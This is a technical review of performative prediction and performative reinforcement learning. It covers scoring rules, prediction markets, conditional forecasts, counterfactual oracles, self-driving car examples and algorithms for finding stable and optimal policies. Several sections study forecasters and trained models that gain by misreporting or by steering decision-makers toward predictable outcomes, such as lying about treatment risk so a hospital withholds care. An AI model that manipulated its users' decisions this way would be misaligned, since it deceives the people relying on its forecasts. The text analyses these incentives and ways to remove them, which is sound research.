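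Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, propose changing the payment itself. They would score a forecast by an unbiased estimate of its distance from the true probabilities that it brings about. For a yes-or-no event, one such penalty is

(p − y₁)(p − y₂),

where y₁ and y₂ are two independent outcomes that follow the same forecast, each counted as 1 or 0. Its average is (p − f(p))², which is zero for every fixed point and positive for every other forecast. The forecaster gains nothing by making the event more predictable. The same idea works for any number of outcomes, because the impossibility theorem covers only rules that use a single outcome. A hospital could apply this penalty to pairs of similar patients with the same forecast. A newspaper could not apply it to a bank run, which happens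 once or not at all.

### Prediction markets

A forecaster with little influence has little reason to exaggerate, so a buyer might divide the influence among many forecasters. Oesterheld and colleagues model a market whose forecast is a weighted average of its traders' forecasts. The traders affect the event only through this average, and a proper scoring rule scores each of them separately. In equilibrium, a trader's error is at most the trader's weight times the limit on a single forecaster's error.

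In the first example, ten equal traders under the quadratic rule would each forecast 0.705, when the true probability is 0.701. A single forecaster would report 0.767.

A large trader can still distort the market. Suppose one trader has half the weight and many tiny traders share the rest. The tiny traders forecast the true probability, 0.703, but the large trader forecasts 0.725, so the market forecast is 0.714. Readers would get a more accurate forecast from the tiny traders than from the market, but if all readers relied on the tiny traders, those traders would become the influential ones.

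The model assumes that each trader knows f and makes one forecast. It also does not solve the problem of several fixed points, since a market of tiny traders could settle on any of the three bank-run forecasts.

### Forecasts for each decision

A forecast often affects the outcome only through someone's decision. In a simplified Covid-19 example from Boeken and colleagues, policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many cases is above 1/2. There are few cases with distancing and many without it, so no single forecast can be right. But a forecaster can correctly predict both the outcome with distancing and the outcome without it, whatever the policymakers then do.

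This works if the forecast influences the outcome only through the decision, and nothing else influences both decision and outcome. Boeken and colleagues prove that if one knows only which variables affect which, this kind of separation is also necessary to guarantee that a correct conditional forecast exists. Such separation would be hard to achieve for the bank run, because the forecast affects the outcome through the decisions of thousands of depositors. A forecast conditional on how many of them withdraw their money would come close to assuming the outcome it is meant to predict.

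Conditional forecasts give forecasters a new reason to lie. Hudson describes a hospital that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No single forecast is right, and the one with the best score is exactly 70%, which leaves these patients without extra care.

Suppose the hospital instead asks for a forecast under each option and chooses the option with the lower predicted risk. If the forecaster is honest, the hospital provides the extra care and his quadratic score is 0.68. If he claims that the risk with extra care is 95%, the hospital withholds it, and his correct forecast of 90% without extra care scores 0.82. Nobody discovers the lie, because the hospital never provides the extra care.

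Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem is general. If there is one forecaster and the decision-maker always picks the option with the best forecast, no symmetric scoring rule ensures honesty about the chosen option. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so the decision-maker doesn't have to build her preferences into it.

The decision maker can avoid this result by choosing at random. If she takes each option with a known probability and divides the score by the probability of the option taken, the probabilities cancel and the expected payment is the sum of the scores for all the options. The forecaster then gains nothing by influencing the choice. But Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, show that strict honesty about every option requires giving every option some chance of being chosen, so the hospital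 would have to withhold extra care from a few patients who needed it.

In another approach, from Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules*, the expert recommends an action and forecasts its result. The hospital could pay him more when patients survive, giving him a reason to recommend the care. Boeken and colleagues show that adding a suitably scaled proper score also makes him report the probabilities accurately. This approach gives up symmetry, since the hospital must put a value on each outcome. Valuing outcomes is easy for survival and death, but much harder for a broad economic or political decision.

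### Competing forecasters

Hudson uses two or more forecasters to avoid both randomisation and payment by results. Each receives a proper score for the option taken, minus the average score of the others. The decision-maker judges each option only by its most favourable forecast, then picks the best option.

Suppose both the hospital's forecasters claim that the risk with extra care is 95%. The hospital withholds the care, both correctly forecast a 90% risk without it, and each receives zero. If one switches to the honest figure of 20%, the hospital provides the care, and he scores 0.68 to his rival's −0.445. The shared lie is therefore not an equilibrium, because the forecaster who switches receives the difference of 1.125 and his rival loses the same amount.

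Making the outcome more predictable raises both forecasters' scores equally, so it no longer gives either an advantage. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker picks her preferred option and the forecasts for it are honest. Among symmetric rules, only these zero-sum rules can do this, so Hudson thinks incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

The forecasters have a weaker reason to be honest about options the decision-maker doesn't take. She could always choose an option on which the forecasters disagree, if there is one. Honesty would then be strictly better for every option, but small errors could lead her to a bad choice.

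Hudson also assumes that the forecasters share the same information. If one instead knows nothing and always forecasts 50%, its quadratic score is 0.5 whatever happens. Subtracting this constant from the informed forecaster's score doesn't change that forecaster's incentives, so it again benefits from making the outcome predictable.

Two copies of one model would have the same information, but the result would then depend on how they reason. The equilibrium requires each copy to treat the other's forecast as fixed, just as causal decision theory treats the contents of Newcomb's boxes as fixed. A copy that reasoned evidentially would expect the other to make the same report, so it would expect a payment of zero whatever it reported and would have no incentive to be honest.

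In a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, Hudson compared zero-sum training with ordinary training on the logarithmic score. Under ordinary training, average accuracy over all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, as the models learned to steer the decision-maker towards predictable actions. The decision-maker's results also stopped improving early. Zero-sum training produced more accurate forecasts overall and better results for the decision-maker. Hudson let the ordinary training take account of each forecast's effect on the decision, so the comparison shows that competition can remove an incentive to manipulate, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training creates one.

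### Forecasts that nobody reads

An AI oracle is a system that only answers questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes rewarding an oracle only for answers that nobody reads. In a small random share of cases, an "erasure event" hides the answer from people, and an automatic program later scores it against what happened. In all other cases, the oracle receives no reward and shuts down before anyone reads the answer. The oracle therefore does best by predicting what will happen if nobody sees its answer, and it gains nothing by influencing readers.

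Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones. For example, if a company would make a profit of 6 with the forecast hidden, the network would forecast 6, but publishing that forecast would raise the profit to 7.8. The fixed-point forecast would be 10.5.

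This inaccuracy is sometimes useful. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future dangers want warnings that won't come true because someone acts on them. If patients without a readable forecast received no extra care, the hospital's oracle would forecast a 90% risk of death, which would prompt doctors to provide that care.

The oracle learns only from cases in which its answer is hidden. If one answer in a hundred is hidden, it needs a hundred questions, on average, for each scored example. It can't learn whether a new treatment works unless someone tries the treatment when the answer is hidden. People also can't respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle would then be predicting a world in which they had read the second one's answer.

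### What accuracy means when forecasts guide treatment

In *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, Zezulka and Genin object that accuracy is ambiguous when people use a forecast to decide whom to help. In one of their examples, a model trained on hospital records predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who had asthma. Asthmatic patients in the records had done well because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. The forecast was accurate for patients who received the usual care, but a doctor might take it to mean that asthmatic patients would do well at home.

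A fixed-point forecast could be harmful too. Suppose a patient's chance of extra care equals the forecast risk of death, and the care again lowers the real risk from 90% to 20%. The only honest forecast is 53%. About half the patients then receive the care and 53% die, although treating everyone would reduce deaths to 20%.

A forecast of 100% would get everyone treated, but it would be wrong by 80 percentage points. Zezulka and Genin also reject choosing forecasts for their good effects. They expect people who suspect they are being steered to stop trusting the forecasts. And if officials disagree about who should get scarce help, forecasts designed to serve one side's goals cannot inform the debate.

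They recommend forecasting the outcome under each available decision. In the hospital example, the two forecasts are 90% and 20%, and both remain correct whichever option the hospital chooses. I think this is a better standard than a fixed point whenever the forecast affects the outcome mainly through one identifiable decision. Oesterheld and colleagues also accept that a fixed point can be honest without being desirable.

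A counterfactual oracle might not meet this standard. If doctors who saw no forecast still sent asthmatic patients to intensive care, the oracle would predict a low risk, as the original model did.

Forecasting each option separately requires that the forecast not change how well a treatment works, as it might if doctors relaxed after reading that a patient would do well in hospital. It also requires evidence about treatments that patients of a given type rarely received. Hospitals had sent few asthmatic patients home, so their records contained little information about how such patients would do without intensive care.

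## Reinforcement learning when the environment depends on the policy

A self-driving car makes a long series of decisions. Other drivers' reactions to the car can change how well each decision turns out and which situations the car meets next.

Bell and colleagues extend the Markov decision process to cover such cases and call the result a Newcomblike decision process. Mandal and colleagues also extend it, writing M(π) for the Markov decision process that results from deploying the policy π. In the table, s is the current state, a is the action and s′ is the next state.

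| | Newcomblike decision process | M(π) |
|---|---|---|
| Next state | A random draw, T(s, a, π) | Transition probabilities P_π |
| Reward | A random draw, R(s, a, s′, π) | A function r_π(s, a) |
| Starting state | Not part of the definition | Drawn from a fixed distribution ρ |
| Condition on policies | Ratifiable | Performatively stable |

The two models are nearly the same, because averaging over the random draws turns the first into the second. In both, we can ask what would happen if a car known for giving way did not give way on one occasion.

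Neither model assumes that other people respond rationally. Bell and colleagues point out that most people do not reason well about unlikely disasters such as car crashes and rely on a simplified idea of how a self-driving car behaves.

### A car that gives way

Some evidence suggests that drivers take advantage of cautious cars. Ma and Zhang (2022), in *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic*, showed recorded traffic scenes to 36 drivers and told them whether the other vehicle was automated. The first scenes showed automated cars driving defensively. Later videos stopped before showing what the other vehicle would do, so the drivers had to rely on their expectations. The 12 drivers classified as aggressive chose aggressive moves more often against automated cars than against human drivers, while the 12 classified as defensive showed no such difference. The participants answered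 questions instead of driving, so the experiment measured intentions.

A driver in InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It's Not Just Her* says she goes ahead of Waymo's robotaxis out of turn because she knows they will stop. Wilkins's *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively* reports that the company has experimented with making its usually cautious cars "confidently assertive".

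In a simple model, the car reaches a new junction at each step. Each junction is either clear or contested by another driver trying to cut in. The reward at a clear junction is 0. At a contested junction, the reward is −2 for giving way, because of the lost time, and −5 for standing firm, mostly because of the risk of a crash. If the car gives way with probability p, other drivers contest the next junction with probability 0.1 + 0.8p. The policy therefore changes the transition probabilities but not the rewards.

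In the manufacturer's random trial, the car gives way on half the days and stands firm on the rest. Other drivers contest half the junctions in either case. Giving way costs an average of 1 per junction and standing firm costs 2.5, so the trial favours giving way. But if the cars always give way, drivers will contest 90% of junctions, at an average cost of 1.8. If the cars always stand firm, drivers will contest only 10%, at an average cost of 0.5, which makes this the best policy in the example.

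### Why Bellman's equation fails

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the best policy satisfies Bellman's optimality equation. Let q(s, a) be the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards, and let V(s) be the expected total reward from following the policy throughout. For the best policy, in every state,

V(s) = the highest value of q(s, a) for any action a.

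If some action had a higher value than V(s), the agent could improve the policy by taking that action whenever it was in state s.

This reasoning fails for the car. With a discount factor of 0.9, the action values at a contested junction are:

| Policy | Junctions contested | Value of standing firm | Value of giving way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stand firm | 10% | −9.5 | −6.5 |
| Always give way | 90% | −21.2 | −18.2 |

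The best policy, always standing firm, has a value of −9.5 here. The highest action value in its row is −6.5, so this policy violates the equation. Always giving way satisfies the equation, although its value is only −18.2.

If drivers expect the car to stand firm, giving way once would save 3. But if the manufacturer makes giving way the policy, drivers will contest more junctions, and the values in the second row will apply. Bell and colleagues note that the equation also fails for the best policy in Newcomb's problem.

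*Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) proves a formula that divides the gain from changing policy into the advantage of the new actions in the old environment, the change in rewards, and the change in transition probabilities.

Suppose the car starts at a clear junction and the manufacturer switches from always giving way to always standing firm. The value rises from −16.2 to −4.5, a gain of 11.7. In the old environment, standing firm would lower the value by 24.3, because the car's reward would be 3 lower at each contested junction. The drivers' response to the new policy adds 36, and the reward function does not change. A learning method that compares only action values counts the loss but not the drivers' response, so it favours giving way.

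### Why the best policy may have to randomise

An ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy that never randomises. If the agent chooses at random in some state, its expected reward is a weighted average of the action values, which can't exceed the highest of them. When the environment responds to the policy, changing the action probabilities also changes the values being averaged. This is why, in Death in Damascus, choosing between the two cities with equal probability does better than choosing either one for certain.

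Bell and colleagues give another example, with one state and two actions. If p is the probability of the first action, the expected rewards are

- first action: 1 − 100(p − 1/2)²
- second action: −100(p − 1/2)².

The first action always gives 1 more reward than the second, so the only stable policy is always to take it, which gives an average reward of −24. A policy that takes the first action with probability p has an average reward of p − 100(p − 1/2)². This is highest, at about 0.50, when p = 0.505. The best policy takes the inferior action 49.5% of the time because the environment heavily penalises predictable behaviour.

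### Ratifiable policies and stable policies

An agent's rule can be ratifiable in some states and not in others, so Bell and colleagues define strong ratifiability for a set of states. A policy π is strongly ratifiable on the set if, in each of its states, every action that π might take has the highest action value in M(π). Mandal and colleagues call π performatively stable if no policy has a higher expected total reward in M(π), starting from ρ.

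Both conditions hold the environment M(π) fixed, so results about ordinary Markov decision processes apply. If π is strongly ratifiable in every state, it is also stable:

1. In each state, π takes only actions with the highest value, so V(s) equals that value. The policy therefore satisfies Bellman's equation within M(π).
2. Following a rival policy for one step and then returning to π cannot earn more than π, whatever the starting state.
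3. Following the rival for two steps cannot earn more either. By step 2, the agent would do at least as well by returning to π after the first step. The same argument covers any number of steps.
4. Because of discounting, rewards in the distant future hardly count. Following the rival forever therefore cannot earn more than π.

Conversely, if π sometimes takes an inferior action in a state, always taking the best action there would earn more from that state in M(π). This is the policy improvement argument in textbooks such as *Reinforcement Learning*. So a policy π is strongly ratifiable in every state exactly when it is optimal in M(π) from every starting state.

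### States that the policy never visits

The two conditions can differ, even in a fixed environment, if the policy never visits some states. Suppose there are two states and the discount factor is 0.9. In the first state, stopping gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, while continuing gives no reward and leads to the second state. There the agent can choose a reward of either 0 or 10. The policy stops immediately, but would choose 0 in the second state.

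In the first state, stopping is worth 1. Going on is worth 0.9 × 0 = 0, because an action value assumes the agent follows the policy afterwards. Stopping is therefore ratifiable in the only state the policy visits. But going on and then taking 10 is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the policy is not stable.

The agent has to change both choices to benefit. If it goes on with probability x and then takes 10 with probability y, its expected reward is

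1 + x(9y − 1).

As long as y is below 1/9, going on lowers the reward, so the policy is stable against small changes but not large ones.

A policy that is ratifiable in the states it visits is not always even a local optimum. If the reward for stopping were 0 instead of 1, the expected reward would be 9xy. Stopping would still be ratifiable, but a small increase in both x and y would raise the expected reward.

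*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes two tests, both of which use the policy's action values to compare a rival's actions with the policy's in each state. The global test weights each state by how often the rival would visit it, discounting later visits. In the two-state example, the rival that takes the 10 loses 1 in the first state and gains 0.9 × 10 in the second. Its total gain is 8, the difference between 9 and 1.

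The local test weights states by the deployed policy's visits, so the second state has no weight and the rival appears to lose 1. A policy passes the local test exactly when it is ratifiable in every state it visits. The paper proves that this is equivalent to the reward having no positive slope in any direction of change, with the environment held fixed.

A stable policy can also be unratifiable in a state it never visits. Suppose drivers never cut in on a car that they know will stand firm, so the chance of a contested junction is 0.9p instead of 0.1 + 0.8p. A car that starts at a clear junction and always stands firm never meets a contested one, so it incurs no penalty and its policy is stable. At a contested junction, however, the car would do better to give way, so game theorists would say that its threat to stand firm is not credible.

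These differences disappear if the policy has some chance of visiting every state. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) makes the stronger assumption that every policy visits each state at least some minimum share of the time.

Unvisited states also complicate the proof that a stable policy exists. The proof uses Kakutani's theorem, which requires an average of best responses to be a best response too. If stopping pays 9 in the two-state example, a policy that stops is as good as one that goes on and takes 10, even if the first would take 0 in the state it never reaches. Averaging the two policies' action probabilities gives a policy that earns only 6.75, because it sometimes goes on and then takes 0. Mandal and colleagues therefore average how often each policy takes each action in each state. The resulting policy earns 9,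 the same as tossing a coin at the start and then keeping to one of the two policies.

### When randomising over policies is not enough

For a predictive model with a convex loss, a developer can always find a nearly stable mixture, no matter how people respond. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* shows that this is not true of policies.

In a simple version of its example, an agent chooses twice between actions A and B, and wins 1 if it chooses the safe action both times. Action A is safe both times in one possible environment, and action B is in the other. Each policy brings about whichever environment gives it the lower chance of winning.

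If the agent takes the first action with probabilities y₁ and y₂, its chance of winning is y₁y₂ in one environment and (1 − y₁)(1 − y₂) in the other. The smaller of these is at most 1/4, so no mixture of policies wins more than a quarter of the time. But in the environments that a mixture brings about, either always taking the first action or always taking the second would have won at least half the time. Every mixture therefore falls short of global stability by at least 1/4.

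If the agent had to choose only once, it could win half the time, and some mixtures would be arbitrarily close to stable. With two choices, the chance of winning is a product of probabilities, so the problem is no longer convex. The agent can still find mixtures that come arbitrarily close to passing the local test.

### What learning agents do

Value-based learners estimate the value of each action and, more and more often, take the one with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner's policy converges and its estimates become accurate, the final policy is strongly ratifiable in every state that the learner visits infinitely often. They also prove that some learners almost surely never converge in one three-action problem, even though that problem has a ratifiable policy.

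In the two-state example, a learner that keeps exploring both states therefore can't settle on stopping. But it also can't settle on always standing firm in the original car example, even though that is the best policy there.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that evaluates whole policies instead of single actions. An infra-Bayesian agent can consider several models of the world without assigning probabilities to them. It chooses the policy with the highest expected reward under the model least favourable to that policy.

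They tested the agent on Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The predictor's accuracy α ranged from 0.5, which is random guessing, to 1. An agent that takes one box with probability p earns an average of

10[p(2α − 1) + 1 − α] + 1 − p.

The expected reward rises with p if α is above 0.55, so the best policy is to take one box above that threshold and both boxes below it. The agent consistently chose the better policy, and it also chose optimally in Death in Damascus and the coordination game.

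These tests are weak evidence that such an agent could learn to handle policy-dependent environments. Aryal and colleagues gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. Any program that calculated each policy's expected reward from the same information would have chosen equally well.

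## Finding stable and optimal policies

Retraining a policy can fail in the same way as retraining a forecast. In Death in Damascus, a man who always plays the best response to the last environment goes to Aleppo, then Damascus, then Aleppo again. Mandal and colleagues prevent such jumps by adding a penalty for concentrating on a few actions. They prove that retraining then converges to a policy stable under the penalised reward.

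### Retraining over occupancy measures

A policy can be described by its occupancy measure d(s, a), the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. Let h be 1/(1 − discount factor), the combined weight of all time steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, h is 10. If the self-driving car starts at a clear junction and always gives way, 1.9 of its 10 discounted visits are to clear junctions and 8.1 are to contested ones. Giving way at a contested junction has a reward of −2, so the total discounted reward is −2 × 8.1 = −16.2.

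The total reward is the sum of d(s, a) × r(s, a), which is linear in d. For d to be possible, visits to each state must equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted flow into it from all states, and this condition is also linear. The developer recovers the policy by dividing d(s, a) by the total visits to s.

Each round of the method has three steps.

1. Deploy the current policy and observe the resulting rewards and transition probabilities.
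2. Among the occupancy measures that are possible under those transition probabilities, find the one with the highest value of Σ d(s, a)r(s, a) − (λ/2) Σ d(s, a)².
3. Convert it into a policy, which becomes the next one to deploy.

The second term in step 2 is the penalty, or regulariser, and λ sets its strength. Mandal and colleagues assume that when d changes by some distance, the rewards change by at most ε_r times that distance and the transition probabilities by at most ε_p times it. With S states, retraining converges to a single stable occupancy measure if

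λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5Sε_p) h⁴.

The regulariser has the same role as strong convexity in the contraction theorem for forecasts, but the proof needs an extra idea because the set of possible occupancy measures changes between rounds. In prediction, the developer chooses from the same set of models every round. In reinforcement learning, the best occupancy measure for one environment may be impossible in the next. For example, the car will have 8.1 contested visits if drivers expect it to give way and 0.9 if they expect it to stand firm, whatever it does.

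Mandal and colleagues therefore study the dual problem, which has one variable for each state, roughly the value of an extra visit to that state. The range of these variables does not depend on the transitions. They prove that retraining brings the dual solutions closer together, and use this to derive a result about occupancy measures.

### What the regulariser does and what it costs

Suppose the man in Damascus chooses once per deployment, and survival is worth 10. If the last policy went to Aleppo with probability p, the penalised best response is

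p′ = 1/2 − (10/λ)(p − 1/2).

With λ = 20, a man who starts at 0.7 moves to 0.4, then 0.55, then 0.475, approaching the stable value of 1/2. With λ = 10, he alternates between 0.7 and 0.3.

The regulariser does no harm here because the stable policy is already evenly spread. In Newcomb's problem with 5 in the transparent box, the only stable policy without the regulariser is always to take both boxes. With λ = 20, the stable policy takes one box 37.5% of the time, although always taking both would earn 1.875 more in the environment this policy creates. The regularised policy earns 6.875, compared with 5 for always taking both once the environment has responded to that choice, but only because the regulariser favours mixing and mixing happens to help in this problem.

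The theorem may require a much stronger penalty than this. With two states, two actions, h = 10, ε_r = 0 and ε_p = 0.01, λ must exceed about 34,000. If rewards are between 0 and 1, their total is at most 10, so the reward would have almost no effect on the policy, which would spread its visits as evenly as possible.

Mandal and colleagues also show that, with a suitable regulariser, the penalised policy falls short of the best response to its own environment by at most S^(3/2)(ε_r + Sε_p)h⁶, up to a constant factor. This is about 57,000 in the same example, so the bound is informative only if people hardly respond to the policy. Mandal and colleagues expect that a more careful analysis would improve it.

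A real developer observes only what happens under the deployed policy. If the car never stands firm, its records don't show what happens when it does. For learning from samples, Mandal and colleagues therefore assume that the deployed policy takes each action in each state at least a fixed fraction as often as the next best response would.

### The grid-world experiment

Mandal and colleagues tested retraining in a simulated grid, where several agents jointly steer a character from a start to a goal. The learner proposes a direction at each step, and a majority of the other agents can overrule it. The penalty is 0.01 or 0.02 for entering most cells, 0.5 for entering a dangerous one, and 0.05 for an agent that intervenes. After each deployment, the other agents adjust to the learner's new policy, each using a slightly different map. A parameter β sets how sharply they respond to differences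 in value.

With λ = 1, retraining failed to converge when β was 200, a value that makes the other agents switch abruptly. With β = 10, it converged only if λ was large enough, and it converged faster as λ increased. A version of retraining that took gradient steps also converged when the steps were small, but diverged when they were large. When the learner had only sampled runs, it ended up near the stable policy, and more runs brought it closer.

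The successful runs were probably far outside the theorem's guarantee. Even with two states and h = 10, λ = 1 meets the condition only if 2ε_r + 10ε_p is below three millionths. The credit-scoring simulation also converged under weaker conditions than the theory required. In both cases, the researchers chose the formula for the response.

### Gradual responses, large problems and several learners

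The other agents in the grid adapt fully after every deployment. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) instead lets each environment depend on the previous one as well as on the policy. It assumes that each environment's sensitivity to the previous one is below 1, so the environment settles if the policy stays the same.

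A developer can deploy each policy several times before retraining. Rank and colleagues propose a method that trains on data from all those deployments instead of only the last. This helps most when the environment changes slowly. With ten deployments per retraining and an influence above 0.91, their bounds allow each deployment to collect about 15% as many samples as training on the last deployment alone would need. In their simulations, the method also converged faster than ordinary retraining and found better policies.

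*Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) assumes that the transition probabilities are linear functions of a set of features, so the developer doesn't have to treat every state separately, which is impractical when there are many states. Regularised retraining still converges, and the result approaches an optimal policy as the environment's response shrinks to zero.

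Chen and Huang describe two more variants from 2025. Pollatos and colleagues find a stable policy that is robust to corruption in some of the training data. Sahitaj and colleagues replace the single learner with several in a potential game, where a single function changes by exactly as much as any learner's own reward when that learner alone changes its policy. They show that the learners can reach a performatively stable equilibrium.

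### Local stability without assumptions

These methods need the environment to respond smoothly. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, from September 2026, drops this condition by letting the developer deploy a mixture of policies, as Farina and Perdomo did for forecasts. The result depends on whether the mixture must pass the local test or the global test. The local test weights each state by how often the deployed policy visits it, while the global test uses how often the rival policy visits it.

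For the local test, the paper uses Hedge, a no-regret algorithm that shifts probability towards actions that have done well. After each deployment, it multiplies the probability of each action a in each state s by

exp(η × w(s) × q(s, a)),

and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Here η is a step size, w(s) is the share of discounted time that the policy spent in s, and q(s, a) is the action value. The developer keeps a record of the policies and uses an equal mixture of them.

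1. In each state, treat w(s) × q(s, a) as the gain from action a. Hedge guarantees low regret for any sequence of gains, so it does not matter how the environment chose them.
2. Add up the regret over all states. Because the gains already include the deployed policy's visits, the average per round is the local stability gap, apart from a factor of h.
3. The total regret grows only as the square root of the number of rounds T, so the gap shrinks towards zero.

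With A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the gap is at most h²√(S ln A/(2T)). For two states, two actions and h = 10, the highest possible total reward is 10, and about 7,000 rounds guarantee a gap below 1.

### Why changing transitions are harder

The global test weights each state by how often the rival policy would visit it, and this frequency changes with the transition probabilities. Suppose that in some state the rival's action is worth 1 more than the deployed policy's in one round and 1 less in the next. The regret in that state over the two rounds is zero, but if the rival would spend 90% of its time there in the first round's environment and 10% in the second's, its average advantage is 0.4 per round.

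This can't happen in prediction, because a rival model is scored on the same cases as the deployed one. It also can't happen if the policy affects only the rewards, since how often the rival would visit each state then stays the same from round to round.

The earlier two-choice example, which has no globally stable mixture, is a special case of the paper's "survival chain", in which an agent passes through n stages. At each stage, one action is safe and the other ends the run with probability x. An agent that survives every stage receives a reward of 1 at every later step. Action A is always safe in one environment, and action B is always safe in the other. Each policy brings about the environment in which an agent following it is less likely to survive. The two-choice example had n = 2 and x = 1. The acknowledgements credit the AI model Fable 5 with generating the chain.

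Suppose there are ten stages and x is 20%.

1. A policy that takes A half the time at every stage survives with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, in either environment. No policy does better in the environment it brings about, because leaning towards one action at any stage lowers the product of its two survival chances.
2. A rival that always takes A would survive for certain in one environment and 11% of the time in the other. A rival that always takes B would have the same chances in reverse.
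3. In either environment, the two rivals therefore survive 55% of the time on average. So for any mixture of policies, at least one rival would have survived at least 55% of the time, while the mixture survives at most 35% of the time.

Even a small danger at each stage can have this effect. If x is only 2% but there are 100 stages, the difference is again about 20 percentage points.

The developer can come close to passing the local test by mixing two policies equally. At every stage, one policy takes A slightly more than half the time and the other takes it slightly less than half the time. Each action is then safe half the time, so changing the agent's action at a single stage gains almost nothing. A rival gains only by changing every stage together, because surviving one stage matters only if the agent survives the rest.

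### How much the transitions can vary

A developer can get closer to global stability if the transition probabilities stay within a limited range. Suppose that for each state and action, they are always within a total distance ε_P of some fixed probabilities. They may jump anywhere within that range. The paper proves that Hedge without the weight w(s) then has a global stability gap of at most

h²√(ln A/(2T)) + h²(h − 1)ε_P.

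The first term shrinks with more rounds, but the second does not. With h = 10, the second term is 900ε_P, which is below the highest possible total reward only if ε_P is below about 0.011. For the self-driving car, the chance of a contested junction ranges from 10% to 90%, so ε_P is 0.8 and the bound guarantees nothing.

The paper also gives a lower bound proportional to ε_P and concludes that an error of this size is unavoidable for learners that see only their own policies' results. In the proof, one of K actions, unknown to the learner, is slightly better than the others if the policy takes it less than half the time, and slightly worse otherwise. However, the proof covers only learners that see at most K/(24ε_P²) runs, which is 83 runs for 20 actions and ε_P = 0.1.

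With more data, the learner could identify the special action. She could then mix a policy that takes it half the time with one that takes it slightly less often, and this mixture would be almost globally stable. In the survival chain, some error remains however much data she has, but for two stages this error is proportional to ε_P², which is much smaller when ε_P is small.

Several learners who each use weighted Hedge also reach local stability, no matter how the environment responds to them. But they can fail to reach global stability, even in a fixed game. For example, in a two-player survival chain, the second player can choose which action is safe, as the environment did before. For potential games, the paper gives a gradient method that gets close to global stability if the learners' policies have little effect on the potential.

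### Following the full slope to an optimal policy

All these methods are designed to find stable policies. To find an optimal policy, the developer can follow the full slope, which includes the environment's response, as performative gradient descent does for forecasts.

If the car gives way with probability p and starts at a clear junction, its total reward is

9(0.1 + 0.8p)(3p − 5).

The first bracket is the chance that a junction is contested, and the second is the average reward there. At p = 0.5, raising p increases that average reward, which contributes 13.5 to the slope. It also leads more drivers to cut in, which contributes −25.2. Ordinary gradient steps follow only the 13.5 term, so they make the car give way more often. The full slope is −11.7, so following it makes the car stand firm more often.

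Basu and colleagues derive a general formula for the full slope. It is the expected discounted sum, over all steps, of

Adv × (∇log π(a|s) + ∇log P(s′|s, a)) + ∇r(s, a),

where each ∇ is a slope in the policy's parameters and Adv is how much better action a is than the policy's average in state s. The term with π is the ordinary policy gradient. The term with P accounts for changes in the transition probabilities, and the last term accounts for changes in the rewards. Their algorithm, PePG, repeatedly estimates this sum and moves the policy uphill. To use it, the developer needs a formula for how the environment responds, or at least a good estimate of its slope.

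Chen and Huang's method does not need such a formula. It changes the policy slightly in a random direction, deploys the result, and then deploys the policy with the opposite change. The difference in total reward gives the slope in that direction, including the environment's response. For the car, deploying p = 0.51 and p = 0.49 gives total rewards of −15.865 and −15.631, so the slope is −11.7. The method averages many such comparisons and moves the policy a small step towards the actions with the highest estimated slopes.

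### When the slope leads to the optimum

A developer who knows the full slope can still miss the optimal policy. The car's total reward is lowest at p = 0.77, so a developer who starts at p = 0.9 and moves uphill will end up with a car that always gives way, for a total reward of −16.2. A car that always stands firm would get −4.5.

Chen and Huang rule out such local optima by adding a bonus for randomness to the reward, a technique called entropy regularisation. They assume that the environment responds smoothly, that every policy visits each state at least a minimum share of the time, and that the bonus is large enough compared with the environment's response. Under these assumptions, any policy where the slope is zero in every direction is optimal for the reward plus the bonus. It may not be optimal for the original reward.

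Basu and colleagues describe PePG as converging to optimal policies, but their guarantee is much weaker. If the largest reward has size R, total rewards are between −hR and hR. In the main case they analyse, the guarantee allows PePG's best policy to fall short of the optimum by roughly hR, half of that range. In their more general case, this shortfall grows with h², so it can exceed the whole range.

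PePG's experimental results were better than this guarantee suggests. Basu and colleagues compared it with two retraining methods in a grid world over 1,000 rounds and 20 runs. PePG's average total reward rose from about 0 to about 18, or 11 with the entropy bonus. The reward from Mandal and colleagues' retraining method stayed near 0 while its policy hardly changed from round to round, and Rank and colleagues' method improved little. PePG's policy was still changing at the end, so the experiment does not show where it would settle.

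Chen and Huang's experiment used five states and four actions, and the reward for each action was the probability that the policy takes it. Both their method and retraining started with a policy that takes every action equally often. Every action then earns 1/4, so the policy is stable and retraining never changed it, but their method found a better one. With their discount factor of 0.95, the starting policy earns a total of 5 without the bonus, while always taking the same action would earn 20.

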